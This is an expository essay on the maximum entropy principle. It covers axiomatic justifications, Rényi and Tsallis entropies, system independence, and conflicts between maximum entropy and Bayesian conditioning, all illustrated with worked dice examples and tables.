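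Shore and Johnson's axioms concern how a forecaster uses constraints to choose a distribution, whereas Shannon's conditions concern a measure of uncertainty. The axioms cannot distinguish entropy from its square, because squaring changes the values but not which distribution has the highest one. Someone who doubts that entropy measures uncertainty can therefore still accept Shore and Johnson's argument. Caticha (2021) takes this approach furthest in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, which treats entropy as a tool for revising probabilities and holds that it needs no interpretation.

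Other axioms lead to the same rule. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, cites proofs by Paris and Vencovská (1990) and Csiszár (1989), and argues that a single common-sense principle is enough to derive the rule in the narrow setting they study.

### Uffink's reply and the Rényi entropies

Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviewed these consistency arguments and concluded that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. Shore and Johnson had separate information about each system and none about a link between them, and they wrongly concluded from this that the joint probabilities must be the product of the individual ones. Their axiom applies to independent systems, and having separate information about systems does not make them independent.

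Without that step, a whole family of rules meets what Uffink regards as the reasonable part of the axioms. These rules maximise the Rényi entropies, named after the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

R(p) = log(p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p₆^q) / (1 − q)

The positive number q is the order. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary entropy. Orders above 1 give more weight to probable outcomes, and orders below 1 give more to rare ones. At order 2, the sum inside the logarithm is the probability that two independent throws show the same face. For the maximum-entropy forecast with mean 4.5, this probability is 0.228, so the order-2 entropy is 1.479 nats, and the ordinary entropy is 1.614. A fair die has an entropy of 1.792 nats at every order.

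The Tsallis entropy, which the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988 for physical systems with strong correlations, uses the same sum without the logarithm:

T(p) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p₆^q − 1) / (1 − q)

At order 2, Tsallis entropy is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and it fails Shannon's grouping condition. For a given order, it rises whenever Rényi entropy does, so the two select the same distribution under the same constraints. However, Rényi entropy adds across independent systems and Tsallis entropy does not, which is why physicists call Tsallis entropy non-additive. Two fair dice have twice the Rényi entropy of one, but their Tsallis entropy at order 2 is 0.972, compared with 0.833 for one die.

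Jizba and Korbel show that the other axioms still exclude several proposed entropies, including one by Giorgio Kaniadakis that has links to special relativity. They say that singling out ordinary entropy requires a further axiom, which they call strong system independence. It allows a forecaster to use independent distributions for any two separate systems.

### Two dice with separate averages

Suppose a red die and a blue die each average 4 over many throws, and nobody has reported whether their results are linked. The table shows what three entropy orders imply, and its last column gives the expected value of the blue die after the red die shows a 1.

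| Order | Chance of a 1 on one die | That chance squared | Chance of a double one | Blue die after a red 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.106 | 0.0113 | 0.0125 | 3.89 |
| 1 (ordinary entropy) | 0.103 | 0.0106 | 0.0106 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.0091 | 0.0040 | 4.38 |

Maximizing ordinary entropy makes the dice independent. With entropy of order 2, the probabilities for a single die change linearly from face to face, as in the safest forecast under the Brier score. The joint probabilities also rise linearly with the total, from 0.0040 for a double one to 0.0516 for a double six. A double one is then less than half as probable as it would be for independent dice, and a low red throw makes a high blue one more likely, whereas at order 1/2 it makes a high blue one less likely. Nothing in the two reports supports either kind of dependence.

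Whether the order-2 answer breaks the axiom depends on how one reads "treat them separately or together". Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, apply the phrase only to systems that the forecaster knows to be independent. The forecaster then considers only joint distributions that are products. The Rényi entropy of a product is the sum of the two systems' entropies, so every order satisfies the axiom.

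Korbel's June 2026 review, *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, requires instead that the joint calculation give each die the same probabilities as the separate calculation. The order-2 rule passes this test when the averages are 4 but fails when they are 4.5. In the second case, the probability that the red die shows a 1 is 0.024 when calculated alone and 0.040 when calculated together with the blue die, and the joint calculation makes totals of 2, 3 and 4 impossible. This happens because a straight line through the 36 combinations would go below zero for the lowest totals, so the rule sets those probabilities to zero and adjusts the rest. Order 3/2 fails even with averages of 4, though only in the fourth decimal place. Korbel's requirement therefore allows fewer entropies than the review suggests.

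This seems a serious defect in a forecasting rule. The chance of a 1 on the red die should not depend on whether the forecaster also thinks about a blue die. Caticha makes the same point about science in general, which would be impossible if studying one part of the universe required including all the others. Maximizing ordinary entropy always avoids this defect, because the joint distribution it gives is the product of the separate ones.

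### Does silence about a link mean independence?

Pressé and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, argue that if no data connect two events, their probabilities should multiply, and that a rule that produces a correlation anyway adds information that nobody supplied. The order-2 rule in the table does this when it lowers the chance of a double one from 0.0091 to 0.0040.

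Tsallis objected that the axioms suit systems that can be described part by part, without information about how the parts interact, whereas non-additive entropies are for strongly correlated systems, which cannot be described this way. In their *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment* (2015), Pressé and colleagues answered that correlations can enter through the constraints or the reference distribution. Their example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Physicists derive it with ordinary entropy, and the correlations come from the data used as constraints.

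Jizba and Korbel correctly replied that having no information about an interaction is not the same as having no correlation, and they supported this with two cases from physics.

One case concerns a pair of quantum bits, where the only information is the average result of a certain measurement on the pair, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the average is between 0.414 and 0.5, maximising ordinary entropy gives an entangled state, meaning one with a correlation that no mixture of separate states could produce. Yet an unentangled state fits the same average, and the order-2 rule finds one. So maximising ordinary entropy doesn't keep entanglement to a minimum. But the measurement is on both bits at once, so the case is little guide to what to infer from separate reports.

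The other case concerns particles that fly out sideways when protons collide. The effective temperature varies from one collision to the next, so particles from the same collision are correlated. Averaging over collisions gives a distribution with a heavier tail than the exponential one, and curves from the wider family fit it well. The correlation is real in this case, but physicists know where it comes from. They could put a probability distribution on the temperature and work out both the tail and the correlation without changing the entropy.

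Caticha and Giffin accept that their version of the axiom leaves a family of entropies, but they argue that all systems must share one order, and that it must be the order that gives the ordinary entropy. If different systems needed different orders, it would be unclear which to use for the combined system. This argument will not persuade someone who doubts that a universal rule exists, as Korbel does in a review that recommends choosing the entropy according to the structure of the system.

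Independence looks like the better default for a forecaster who has only two separate reports. Giving it up means choosing an order for the entropy, and that order fixes both the direction and the strength of a link the forecaster knows nothing about. But independence is still only a starting assumption, and the lack of any reported link between the two dice does not show that they are independent.

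### Learning the order from data

A forecaster who uses the wider family needs a way to choose the order. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, propose estimating it. To make this possible, they add an axiom that the entropy of a uniform distribution must not depend on the order, so that uniform data cannot favour one order over another. Rényi entropy satisfies the axiom, since a fair die has 1.792 nats at every order. Tsallis entropy does not, because the same die has a value of 2.899 at order 1/2 and 0.833 at order 2, a difference that comes only from the formula.

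The axiom matters when an analyst compares orders, but it does not affect a forecast made at a fixed order, because the two entropies then select the same distribution. With Rényi entropy, the analyst can choose the order that makes the observed data most probable, just as one chooses the weight on the number of spots. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016), a review that sides with Pressé and colleagues, objects that this uses the data twice, once to shape the starting assumptions and once as evidence.

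A fitted order is also poor evidence of a link between systems. It describes the shape of a curve, and a distribution can depart from the exponential shape for many reasons. The rolls of Rudolf Wolf's white die departed from it because the die was too long in one direction, a defect that did not involve any other die.

Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy: When and Why you need it*, nevertheless treat an order other than 1 as a sign that strong system independence has failed. Their example is a row of 100 yes-or-no variables that changes value exactly four times, so neighbours nearly always agree. They drew 1,000 values for the number of yeses from a power law, and the fitted order was 1.82. A heavy-tailed family was bound to fit such data better than an exponential one. A forecaster can also use the four-change rule directly, by excluding every row that breaks it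 from the list of outcomes.

Their practical test is how fast the number of possible configurations grows with the size of the system. They recommend ordinary entropy when the growth is exponential, as with coins, where each extra coin doubles the number of possible results. If the growth is slower or faster, they recommend the wider family with a fitted order. This conflicts with the paper on learning the order, which Somazzi also co-wrote. That paper points out that the number of possible networks grows faster than exponentially with the number of nodes, yet ordinary entropy works well for random networks. It concludes that unusual growth should be handled through the constraints, not the formula for entropy. Researchers have not settled on this view, and *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) applies the wider family to networks.

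In one of Ferro, Pos and Somazzi's two applied examples, economists model two countries separated by a trade barrier, using separate averages for production and consumption in each. Ordinary entropy makes the two economies independent, although a pandemic or a financial crash could hit both. That is a fair warning about the model, but an order-2 entropy would link the countries in a way unrelated to pandemics, and it could easily get the direction of the dependence wrong.

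The other example concerns the diversity of a forest with two sampled plots, whose entropies are 1.8 and 1.4 nats. Ecologists often report the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. Adding the entropies gives e^3.2, or about 25 species, and subtracting 0.34 nats of shared information gives about 18. Both figures are too high for the forest, because the plots have about 6 and 4 species by the same measure, and pooling them cannot give more than about 10. The figures of 25 and 18 count pairs of species, one from each plot. The correction also relied on a value for the shared information, which an analyst could instead use as a constraint with ordinary entropy.

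### Choosing an entropy for a forecast

Ordinary entropy is the sensible choice for most forecasts, provided that the forecaster looks for links between the quantities before accepting that they are independent. Missed links matter more as the number of quantities grows. Suppose 100 dice each average 4. If they are independent, the average of a single throw of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.17. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, the standard deviation is 0.55. A forecaster adding up the sales of 100 shops or the losses on 100 loans faces the same problem, because the separate averages don't show whether the shops or loans are correlated.

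A forecaster who has an estimate of the correlation can add a constraint on the average product of the two quantities. With ordinary entropy, this adds a term in i × j to the exponent and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. If the forecaster only suspects a common cause, it is better to repeat the calculation with several plausible correlations, positive and negative, and see whether the decision changes. In both cases, readers can see and dispute the assumption more easily than when the dependence is a by-product of the entropy's order.

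Heavy tails don't require a different entropy either. *A maximum entropy framework for non-exponential distributions* (2015) keeps the ordinary entropy formula and changes the constraint. In the simplest case of this kind, a quantity has a known minimum and a known average logarithm. The exponent then contains −λ log x, so the density is proportional to x^(−λ), a power law. Korbel's review points out that the same distribution can result from different entropies, constraints or processes. A good fit to a heavy-tailed curve therefore cannot show which entropy was right.

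The case for another entropy is stronger when the forecaster knows how the outcomes arise and can count the possibilities. Korbel derives formulas for systems where the count of sequences behind ordinary entropy does not apply, such as particles that join into larger structures. The entropy then follows from the process, so the forecaster does not have to fit it.

Anyone who borrows an order from a published paper should also check how that paper defines the average in the constraint. Jizba and Korbel use ordinary expected values, for which orders below 1 produce heavy tails and orders above 1 cut the distribution off. Somazzi and Garlaschelli weight each outcome by its probability raised to the power q, which reverses the pattern, so orders above 1 produce the heavy tails. Taking an order of 1.5 from one kind of study and using it with the other kind of constraint would give a badly wrong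 forecast.

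## Choosing between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating

Shore and Johnson's axioms govern how to choose a distribution that satisfies given constraints. Bayes's rule governs conditioning, which is updating a distribution after learning that an event has occurred. Some information seems to call for both methods, which can then give different answers. Philosophers and physicists have argued since 1971 about which answer to keep.

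### When the methods agree

Suppose each face of a die has probability one-sixth and an observer reports that a hidden throw is odd. Conditioning removes the even faces and scales up the others, so 1, 3 and 5 get one-third each. Maximum entropy treats the report as a constraint that the probability of an odd throw is 1. The uniform distribution over 1, 3 and 5 has the highest entropy under that constraint, so both methods give the same answer.

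This works for any list of outcomes and any series of such reports, because each report only removes outcomes and both methods spread the probability evenly over the rest. If the reference distribution q isn't uniform, minimising relative entropy agrees with conditioning q. For any distribution p confined to an event E,

D(p‖q) = D(p‖q given E) − log q(E)

The last term does not depend on p, so the minimum is at p = q given E.

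Seidenfeld proved the uniform case in 1986. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, gives four conditions that together guarantee agreement, even for a forecaster who already has other constraints:

- The new information is an event that the forecaster's list of outcomes can express.
- It requires only that this event have probability 1.
- It does not contradict the old constraints.
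- The conditioned probabilities still satisfy the old constraints.

For example, a forecaster may know that odd and even throws of a die are equally probable, in which case maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one-sixth. If the forecaster then learns that the throw is above 2, conditioning gives 3, 4, 5 and 6 a probability of one-quarter each. Odd and even throws are still equally probable, so maximum entropy gives the same answer.

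### An odd throw from a die that averages 3.5

Seidenfeld's best-known example violates the fourth condition. A forecaster knows only that a die's expected value is 3.5, then learns that the hidden throw is odd.

| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.0 |
| Maximum entropy with both constraints | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 | 3.5 |

Williamson uses an even throw, which gives the mirror image, with 0.466 on the 2 and 0.216 on the 6.

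The right answer depends on what the 3.5 describes. If it is the average over all throws, it does not apply to the odd throws alone, whose average is 3 for a fair die. A forecaster who keeps 3.5 as the average of the odd throws has to make a 5 more probable to compensate for the missing 4s and 6s. If the die is fair, this forecast scores on average 0.07 bits worse per odd throw, under the logarithmic score, than one giving 1, 3 and 5 equal probabilities.

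A forecaster who announces this policy in advance can also be sure to lose money. Before the throw, they consider 33.3 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar on a 1, with the stake returned if the throw is even. They would pay the same for a bet on a 6, with the stake returned if the throw is odd. A bookmaker sells them both. If the throw is odd, the bookmaker returns the stake on the 6 and buys back the bet on the 1, which the forecaster now values at 21.6 cents. If the throw is even, the same happens with the bets reversed. Either way, the forecaster loses 11.7 cents. Paul Teller published the general form of this argument for conditioning in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis.

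The maximum-entropy answer is correct if 3.5 is the expected value for this throw, given that it is odd. An informant who had examined the die and knew the throw was odd might mean that.

### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

The paradox that Friedman and Shimony raised in 1971, which Caticha blamed on treating the mean as relevant, is a case of a general theorem about forecasters for whom the mean itself is the news. The proof is simplest for the same three-faced die, whose faces each start at one-third. Once the forecaster learns the mean, each face is r times as probable as the face below it, so the probability of a 2 is

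r / (1 + r + r²) = 1 / (r + 1 + 1/r)

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, with equality only when the number is 1. The probability of a 2 is therefore at most one-third, and it reaches that maximum only when r = 1, which corresponds to a mean of 2.

| Mean | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.1 | 0.285 | 0.331 | 0.385 |
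| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| 2.75 | 0.038 | 0.174 | 0.788 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Means below 2 give the same figures with the 1 and the 3 swapped.

If learning the mean counts as conditioning, the forecaster's earlier probability for a 2, which was one-third, must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how probable they thought each mean was. Every mean except 2 leads to a probability below one-third, so the forecaster must have been certain that the mean was 2 before learning it.

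Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, notes that news about the mean can lower the probability of the middle outcome but never raise it. The starting probability was therefore too high unless the forecaster is sure that it won't fall.

The original proof needed an outcome equal to the mean, and an ordinary die has no face with 3.5 spots. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed that requirement. Suppose a forecaster is unsure of the weight λ that the mean will imply. Their probability for face x, before they learn the mean, is

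g(x) = the average over λ of exp(λx) / Z(λ)

Without information, maximum entropy requires g(x) to be one-sixth at all six faces. But exp(λx) curves upwards for every λ except zero, and so does any average that gives weight to such curves. A function that curves upwards cannot take the same value at three points, so the forecaster must be certain that λ is zero and the expected value is 3.5. Someone who thought the mean equally likely to be 2.5 or 4.5 would have to assign probability 0.20 to rolling a 1 and 0.14 to rolling a 3.

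Defenders of Jaynes answered within a year. Tribus and Motroni's *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* argued that having no reason to prefer one value over another and having an expected value at the midpoint lead to the same distribution because they are the same statement. Friedman replied that this assumes the principle in dispute. Measuring the mean gives someone positive information that knowing only the possible values does not.

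The physicist Arthur Hobson argued that if the data contain no information about any link between throws, it is reasonable to be certain that the long-run average will be 3.5, although the prediction may prove wrong because the data were incomplete. Shimony replied that the average depends on the die's centre of mass. A centre of mass nearer one face makes the opposite face more common, so a long-run average of exactly 3.5 requires a rather special position. Being certain of 3.5 therefore means giving zero probability to most positions inside the die. This reply seems decisive for dice, and it is awkward for a principle that is supposed to express ignorance.

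Friedman also considered weaker information, that the mean lies between two limits. Maximum entropy and Bayesian updating then agree only if the forecaster was sure beforehand that the limits would include the midpoint, and learning such limits never changes the forecast.

### Repeated throws

Jaynes could avoid this theorem because the mean of a distribution isn't an event and so needs no prior probability, but the average of N recorded throws is an event. In 1986 Seidenfeld extended the objection to throws that the forecaster regards as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. No exchangeable probabilities reproduce the maximum-entropy forecast for the next throw if the forecaster sets the expected value equal to the observed average, as the constraint rule requires.

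The problem appears after a single throw of an ordinary die. If the throw is a 6, the rule makes a second 6 certain, but if it is a 5, the rule gives a 6 a probability of 0.478 on the next throw. The probability of a 5 followed by a 6 is then one-sixth of 0.478, or 0.080, while the probability of a 6 followed by a 5 is zero. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal.

Longer records don't remove the conflict. For the three-sided die, the argument about the middle face implies that the forecaster must be certain that the first N throws average exactly 2. If the throws are exchangeable, the same is true of any N of the first N + 1 throws. Swapping one throw for another then never changes the total, so every throw must show the same face, which must be a 2. This contradicts the forecaster's initial probability of one-third for a 2.

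The contradiction holds exactly for every finite N, but it may be small. When the record is long, an exchangeable model may give forecasts very close to the maximum-entropy ones. How close they are depends on what the forecaster believed about the die beforehand.

### A three-sided die with a long-run mean of 2

*A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy* (Neapolitan and Jiang, 2014) describes a case where those beliefs matter a great deal. Someone buys a three-sided die at a novelty shop and has no idea whether it is fair. A friend throws it many times and reports only that the average is 2. Equal probabilities give that average, so maximum entropy assigns each face a probability of one-third.

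Neapolitan and Jiang instead treated every three-sided die with the reported mean of 2 as equally probable. On such a die, faces 1 and 3 have the same probability, t, which leaves 1 − 2t for face 2. Since t ranges from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25, the forecast is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. They obtained the same result by starting from a uniform prior over all three-sided dice and applying Bayes's rule as the number of throws grows without limit. They also found the answer intuitively appealing, because face 2 could have any probability up to 1 and the others can't exceed one-half.

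The answer depends on how confident the forecaster is that the die is fair. A Bayesian can express this confidence as a number of imaginary earlier throws that landed on each face. The uniform prior corresponds to one such throw per face.

| Imaginary throws of each face | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.328 | 0.345 | 0.328 |
| 50 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
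| Maximum entropy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Neapolitan and Jiang suggest 50 for a die from a shop that sells reputable gambling equipment, where they think maximum entropy is reasonable. For a die from the novelty shop, they prefer their own solution.

Miller and Soleimani (2015), in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle*, defended assigning one-third to each outcome by counting sequences. Over 1,000 throws, there are more than 10²⁴ times as many sequences with equal frequencies as with frequencies of a quarter, a half and a quarter. They also objected that nothing in the report supports treating all dice as equally probable, an assumption they considered a strong constraint in itself.

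The huge ratio comes from giving every sequence the same probability, which amounts to assuming a fair die. A fair three-sided die averages exactly 2 over 1,000 throws about 1.5% of the time, and a die with probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 does so about 1.8% of the time, so the reported average only slightly favours the second die. Both sides assume something about which dice are common, and Miller and Soleimani make the stronger assumption.

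They also raised a technical objection. The frequencies converge to the die's true probabilities as the number of throws grows, so they thought it inconsistent to keep all sets of counts equally probable. But the frequencies converge this way for a particular die, and the forecaster doesn't know which die it is. Under a uniform prior over dice, all sets of counts are equally probable for any number of throws.

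Finally, they point out that maximum entropy gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 if the forecaster also learns that the average squared score is 4.5. But with three faces, the two averages already determine all the probabilities, so maximizing entropy has no effect on the result.

The Bayesian answer depends on exactly what the friend reports, a weakness that neither side mentions. If the friend says that 1s and 3s occurred in a ratio of 1 to 1, give or take 1%, the uniform prior gives one-third each instead of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. A margin on the ratio allows a larger gap between the probabilities of 1 and 3 when both are common, so it admits more such dice than a fixed margin on the average does. A forecaster using Bayesian updating therefore has to model the report as well as the die.

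The choice makes a moderate difference in this example. If all the dice that fit the report are equally common, the Bayesian forecast's penalty averages 0.085 bits per throw less than that of maximum entropy, which has the same penalty on every such die. If the die never shows a 2, the Bayesian penalty is 0.415 bits higher than that of maximum entropy.

### Jaynes's reply

Jaynes's reply depends on distinguishing a stated mean, which can only be a constraint, from an observed average, which is an event. In the passage Foley and Scharfenaker quote, he added that when N is large, maximum entropy gives the Bayesian answer for a single throw without the longer calculation over all N throws.

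This means the Friedman–Shimony theorem no longer establishes a formal inconsistency, because a forecaster who assigns no prior probabilities to the mean is not committed to certainty about its value. But the principle then applies only to people who know an expected value without having inferred it from data. Friedman noted that no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly. A slot machine's specification can, but the report about Jaynes's die cannot, because it describes past throws. For large N, maximum entropy and Bayesian updating agree about a throw within the record if all sequences are equally probable beforehand, but the three-sided die shows that they can disagree about the next throw even when N is infinite.

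### Williamson's case against conditioning

Most of these authors assumed that conditioning should be preferred when it conflicts with maximum entropy. Williamson argues the reverse, going through the four conditions under which the two methods agree and claiming that maximum entropy gives the better answer whenever a condition fails.

If the news cannot be described using the forecaster's list of outcomes, conditioning requires extending the list and making up new "prior" probabilities after the news arrives. Williamson points out that this could justify moving to any probability. Someone who thinks a patient has a 50% chance of cancer could add the proposition that the moon is not made of blue cheese, declare that cancer has a 99% probability given that proposition, and move to 99%.

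Conditioning also has trouble with news that does more than report an event. Williamson takes an example from Fahiem Bacchus and colleagues (1990). An agent is sure that Peterson is Scandinavian and gives a probability of 0.2 to his being a Swede and 0.8 to his being a Norwegian. The agent also gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, split evenly between the cases where Peterson is a Swede and where he is a Norwegian. When the agent learns that the claim is true, conditioning raises the probability that Peterson is a Swede to 0.5. Maximum entropy treats the 80% as a constraint and gives 0.8, which is clearly better.

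If news contradicts what a forecaster believed, the forecaster had given it a probability of zero, and Bayes's rule gives no answer. With maximum entropy, the forecaster can drop whatever is inconsistent and recalculate. For the die that averages 3.5, Williamson argues that if the average still holds after the report of an even throw, conditioning is wrong because it violates that constraint. If the average no longer holds, the report has changed the constraints as well as announcing an event, and the forecaster should recalculate from those that remain.

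The Peterson example is a stronger objection to careless priors than to conditioning. Most Bayesians would have given Peterson an 80% chance of being a Swede if the claim was true, and would then have reached 80% by conditioning. Williamson replies that the subjective theory doesn't oblige anyone to do this, and that a Bayesian who adds the obligation no longer disagrees with him. That is fair, but conditioning still works for anyone who chooses sensible probabilities.

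Williamson's treatment of repeated evidence is less satisfactory. With no constraints, conditioning on 100 black ravens leaves the probability that the next is black at one-half, just as 99 red draws left the probability for the last ball in the bag at one-half. He says that 100 black ravens also impose a constraint that the next is very probably black. On his account, statistical inference, perhaps with confidence intervals, determines how probable, so the learning happens before maximum entropy is applied.

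Williamson accepts the logic of the betting argument for conditioning but rejects it as a test. He argues that a bookmaker can sometimes profit from anyone who changes their degrees of belief at all, as when everyone knows that the coming evidence cannot count against a proposition. A consistent conditioner should not get into that position, because today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible ones and so cannot rise if it cannot fall.

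### Maximum entropy as an approximation to Bayesian models

Foley and Scharfenaker list writers who derive Bayes's rule from maximum entropy and others who derive maximum entropy from Bayes's rule. They side with the second group. *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* (Porta Mana, 2017) explains most explicitly which Bayesian models lead to the maximum-entropy forecast, and under what conditions.

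One model treats the throws as exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti showed that a forecaster who does so for an unlimited series must act as if the die had fixed long-run frequencies q and as if they had a prior over q. Porta Mana uses a prior that is roughly proportional to

exp(−L × D(q‖r))

where r is the reference distribution and L sets how strongly the forecaster expects q to be near r. The forecaster then learns the average of N throws. Three quantities have to be large for the forecast to approach maximum entropy, namely N, L and the ratio N/L. The number of throws must also be much larger than the number of possible outcomes.

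When N is much larger than L, the data rule out every die whose mean differs from the reported average, and the prior then selects the remaining die with the least relative entropy from r. When L is much larger than N, the prior outweighs the data and the forecast stays at r whatever the average was.

Strong confidence that a die is fair does not produce this result by itself, because the shape of the prior also matters. Suppose the forecaster expresses that confidence as imaginary throws, as in the table for the three-sided die, and a far larger number of real throws then averages 4.5. As the number of imaginary throws grows, the probability of a 6 approaches 0.392 and that of a 1 approaches 0.071, compared with 0.347 and 0.054 under maximum entropy. Neapolitan and Jiang's advice about dice from a reputable shop therefore works when the average is close to the fair value, but is less safe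 for a die like Jaynes's.

Porta Mana's other model assumes that the average of past throws is all anyone needs to know about them to predict the next one. By a theorem of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois, the die's probabilities must then have the exponential form, and a large N is enough to give the maximum-entropy forecast for a stated average. Under this drastic assumption, the forecast stays at one-third each even if the friend with the three-sided die adds that the average squared score was 4.5, whereas the exchangeable model's forecast moves to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Porta Mana therefore prefers the exchangeable model, since users of maximum entropy expect to be able to add constraints.

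The exchangeable model also gives sensible results when there are few throws. If two throws average 5, neither can have been a 1, 2 or 3. The model gives those faces zero probability for either throw, while maximum entropy gives them a combined 13%. For a third throw, the model's probabilities stay close to one-sixth for each face.

Porta Mana concludes that maximum entropy is not a principle, because the result depends on a prior that a forecaster need not adopt. Foley and Scharfenaker accept the same mathematics but defend their entropy-favouring prior as the one that adds the least information. On either view, the method is an approximation whose accuracy a forecaster can check, which is more useful than deciding whether it is a principle.

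### Which method for which information

| What the forecaster learns | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| An event has occurred, such as an odd throw | Condition the existing forecast |
| The chance or expected value for the outcome in question, from a specification or a reliable theory | Impose it as a constraint and maximise entropy |
| The result of every past trial | Condition a prior over the possible dice |
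| Only the average of a few trials | Condition a prior over the possible dice |
| Only the average of very many trials | Maximise entropy as a shortcut, then check against another prior |

The first two rows also cover unreliable reports. If an observer who is wrong 10% of the time says that a throw was odd, a forecaster can either constrain the probability of an odd throw to 0.9 and maximise entropy, or condition on the observer's report. Both methods give each odd face a probability of 0.3 and each even face 0.033.

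The check for the last row is to repeat the calculation with another prior that the forecaster finds equally believable. For Jaynes's die, a uniform prior over dice gives a 6 a probability of 0.342, and the limit for strong confidence in a fair die gives 0.392, so the maximum-entropy answer of 0.347 is near the low end of a modest range. For the three-sided die, the probability of a 2 ranges from one-third to one-half, and a forecaster should report that range or find out more about the die. The shortcut has no such justification when the possible outcomes outnumber the observations.

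The loaded die supports Uffink's (1996) point that the apparent conflict depends on the constraint rule. Its average of 4.5 came from odd and even throws together, so the record doesn't show that even throws alone average 4.5. Under the maximum-entropy probabilities, they average 4.91. When an honest observer reports that the next throw is even, the forecaster should therefore condition on that report, which gives a 6 a probability of 0.587. The alternative figure of 0.466 would be right only if the record-keeper had reported that the even throws averaged 4.5.

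## Revising a distribution when a new constraint arrives

Bayes's rule applies when a forecaster learns that an event has occurred. Sometimes the forecaster instead learns that a probability or average in the current distribution ought to be different. The usual rule is then to minimise relative entropy as before, but with the current distribution as the reference, so that the revision starts from what the forecaster has already learned. The result has the same exponential form as a first forecast. Caticha states the idea behind this rule as a principle of minimal updating, under which beliefs should change only as much as the new information requires.

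Suppose someone files down the loaded die until its expected value is 4. Starting from the forecast with mean 4.5, the rule raises the probability of a 1 from 0.054 to 0.103. Starting from a fair die would give the same result, because both constraints are on the mean and the new one replaces the old one.

Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, gave three reasons to trust the rule of minimizing relative entropy: it agrees with conditioning when the new information is that an event occurred, it agrees with an accepted rule for uncertain evidence, and it avoids unwarranted conclusions. The third reason depends on how well relative entropy measures information.

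### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered evidence that changes a probability without making anything certain. Someone who sees a colour in dim light may decide that it has a 0.7 probability of being blue. Under Jeffrey's rule, the observer sets the probability of "blue" to 0.7 and keeps the relative probabilities of the possibilities within "blue" and within "not blue" unchanged.

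Suppose a forecaster glimpses the next throw of the loaded die and raises the probability of an even number from 0.59 to 0.8. The probability of a six given an even number was 0.587, so the new probability of a six is 0.8 × 0.587, or 0.470.

Minimizing relative entropy gives the same answer. The glimpse fixes only the probability of an even throw, and keeping the old proportions within the even and odd groups adds nothing to the relative entropy, as with the longer lists of outcomes for a die. If the glimpse had left no doubt, 0.8 would become 1 and the rule would reduce to ordinary conditioning.

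The 0.8 has to be the forecaster's overall probability after the glimpse, not a measure of how clear the glimpse was. If the forecaster entered 0.6 after a second glimpse, it would replace the 0.8 instead of combining with it.

The correct update also depends on how the new information was produced. Grünwald and Halpern, in a paper also called *Updating Probabilities*, illustrate this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Conditioning on "not door 3" gives the other doors probability one-half each. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, whereas he could open either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he chooses between them at random, door 2 has probability two-thirds.

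Conditioning on a report works only if the report was equally likely under every outcome it leaves open. Jeffrey's rule needs the same condition within each group of outcomes. When constraints apply to overlapping events, Jeffrey's rule no longer applies and the more general method is to minimize relative entropy. Grünwald and Halpern found no such condition for that case. If the source could have sent either of two such reports, minimizing relative entropy matches a full Bayesian calculation only when adjusting one probability by Jeffrey's rule also produces the other required probability.

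### When the order of the news matters

Suppose a forecaster learns that the loaded die averages 4.5 and that 80% of its throws are even. The table shows the results of starting from a fair die and applying these constraints in different ways.

| Procedure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Share even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, then share | 0.027 | 0.107 | 0.056 | 0.224 | 0.117 | 0.470 | 4.71 | 0.800 |
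| Share, then average | 0.029 | 0.152 | 0.049 | 0.256 | 0.083 | 0.430 | 4.50 | 0.838 |
| Both together | 0.035 | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.105 | 0.419 | 4.50 | 0.800 |

Each update guarantees only the constraint it imposes. Imposing the share of even throws raises the average to 4.71, and imposing the average raises the share to 0.838. Repeatedly alternating between the two updates converges to the distribution in the last row. The order does not matter if the final update includes every constraint that still holds, so starting from the fair die or from the forecast with mean 4.5 gives the same result.

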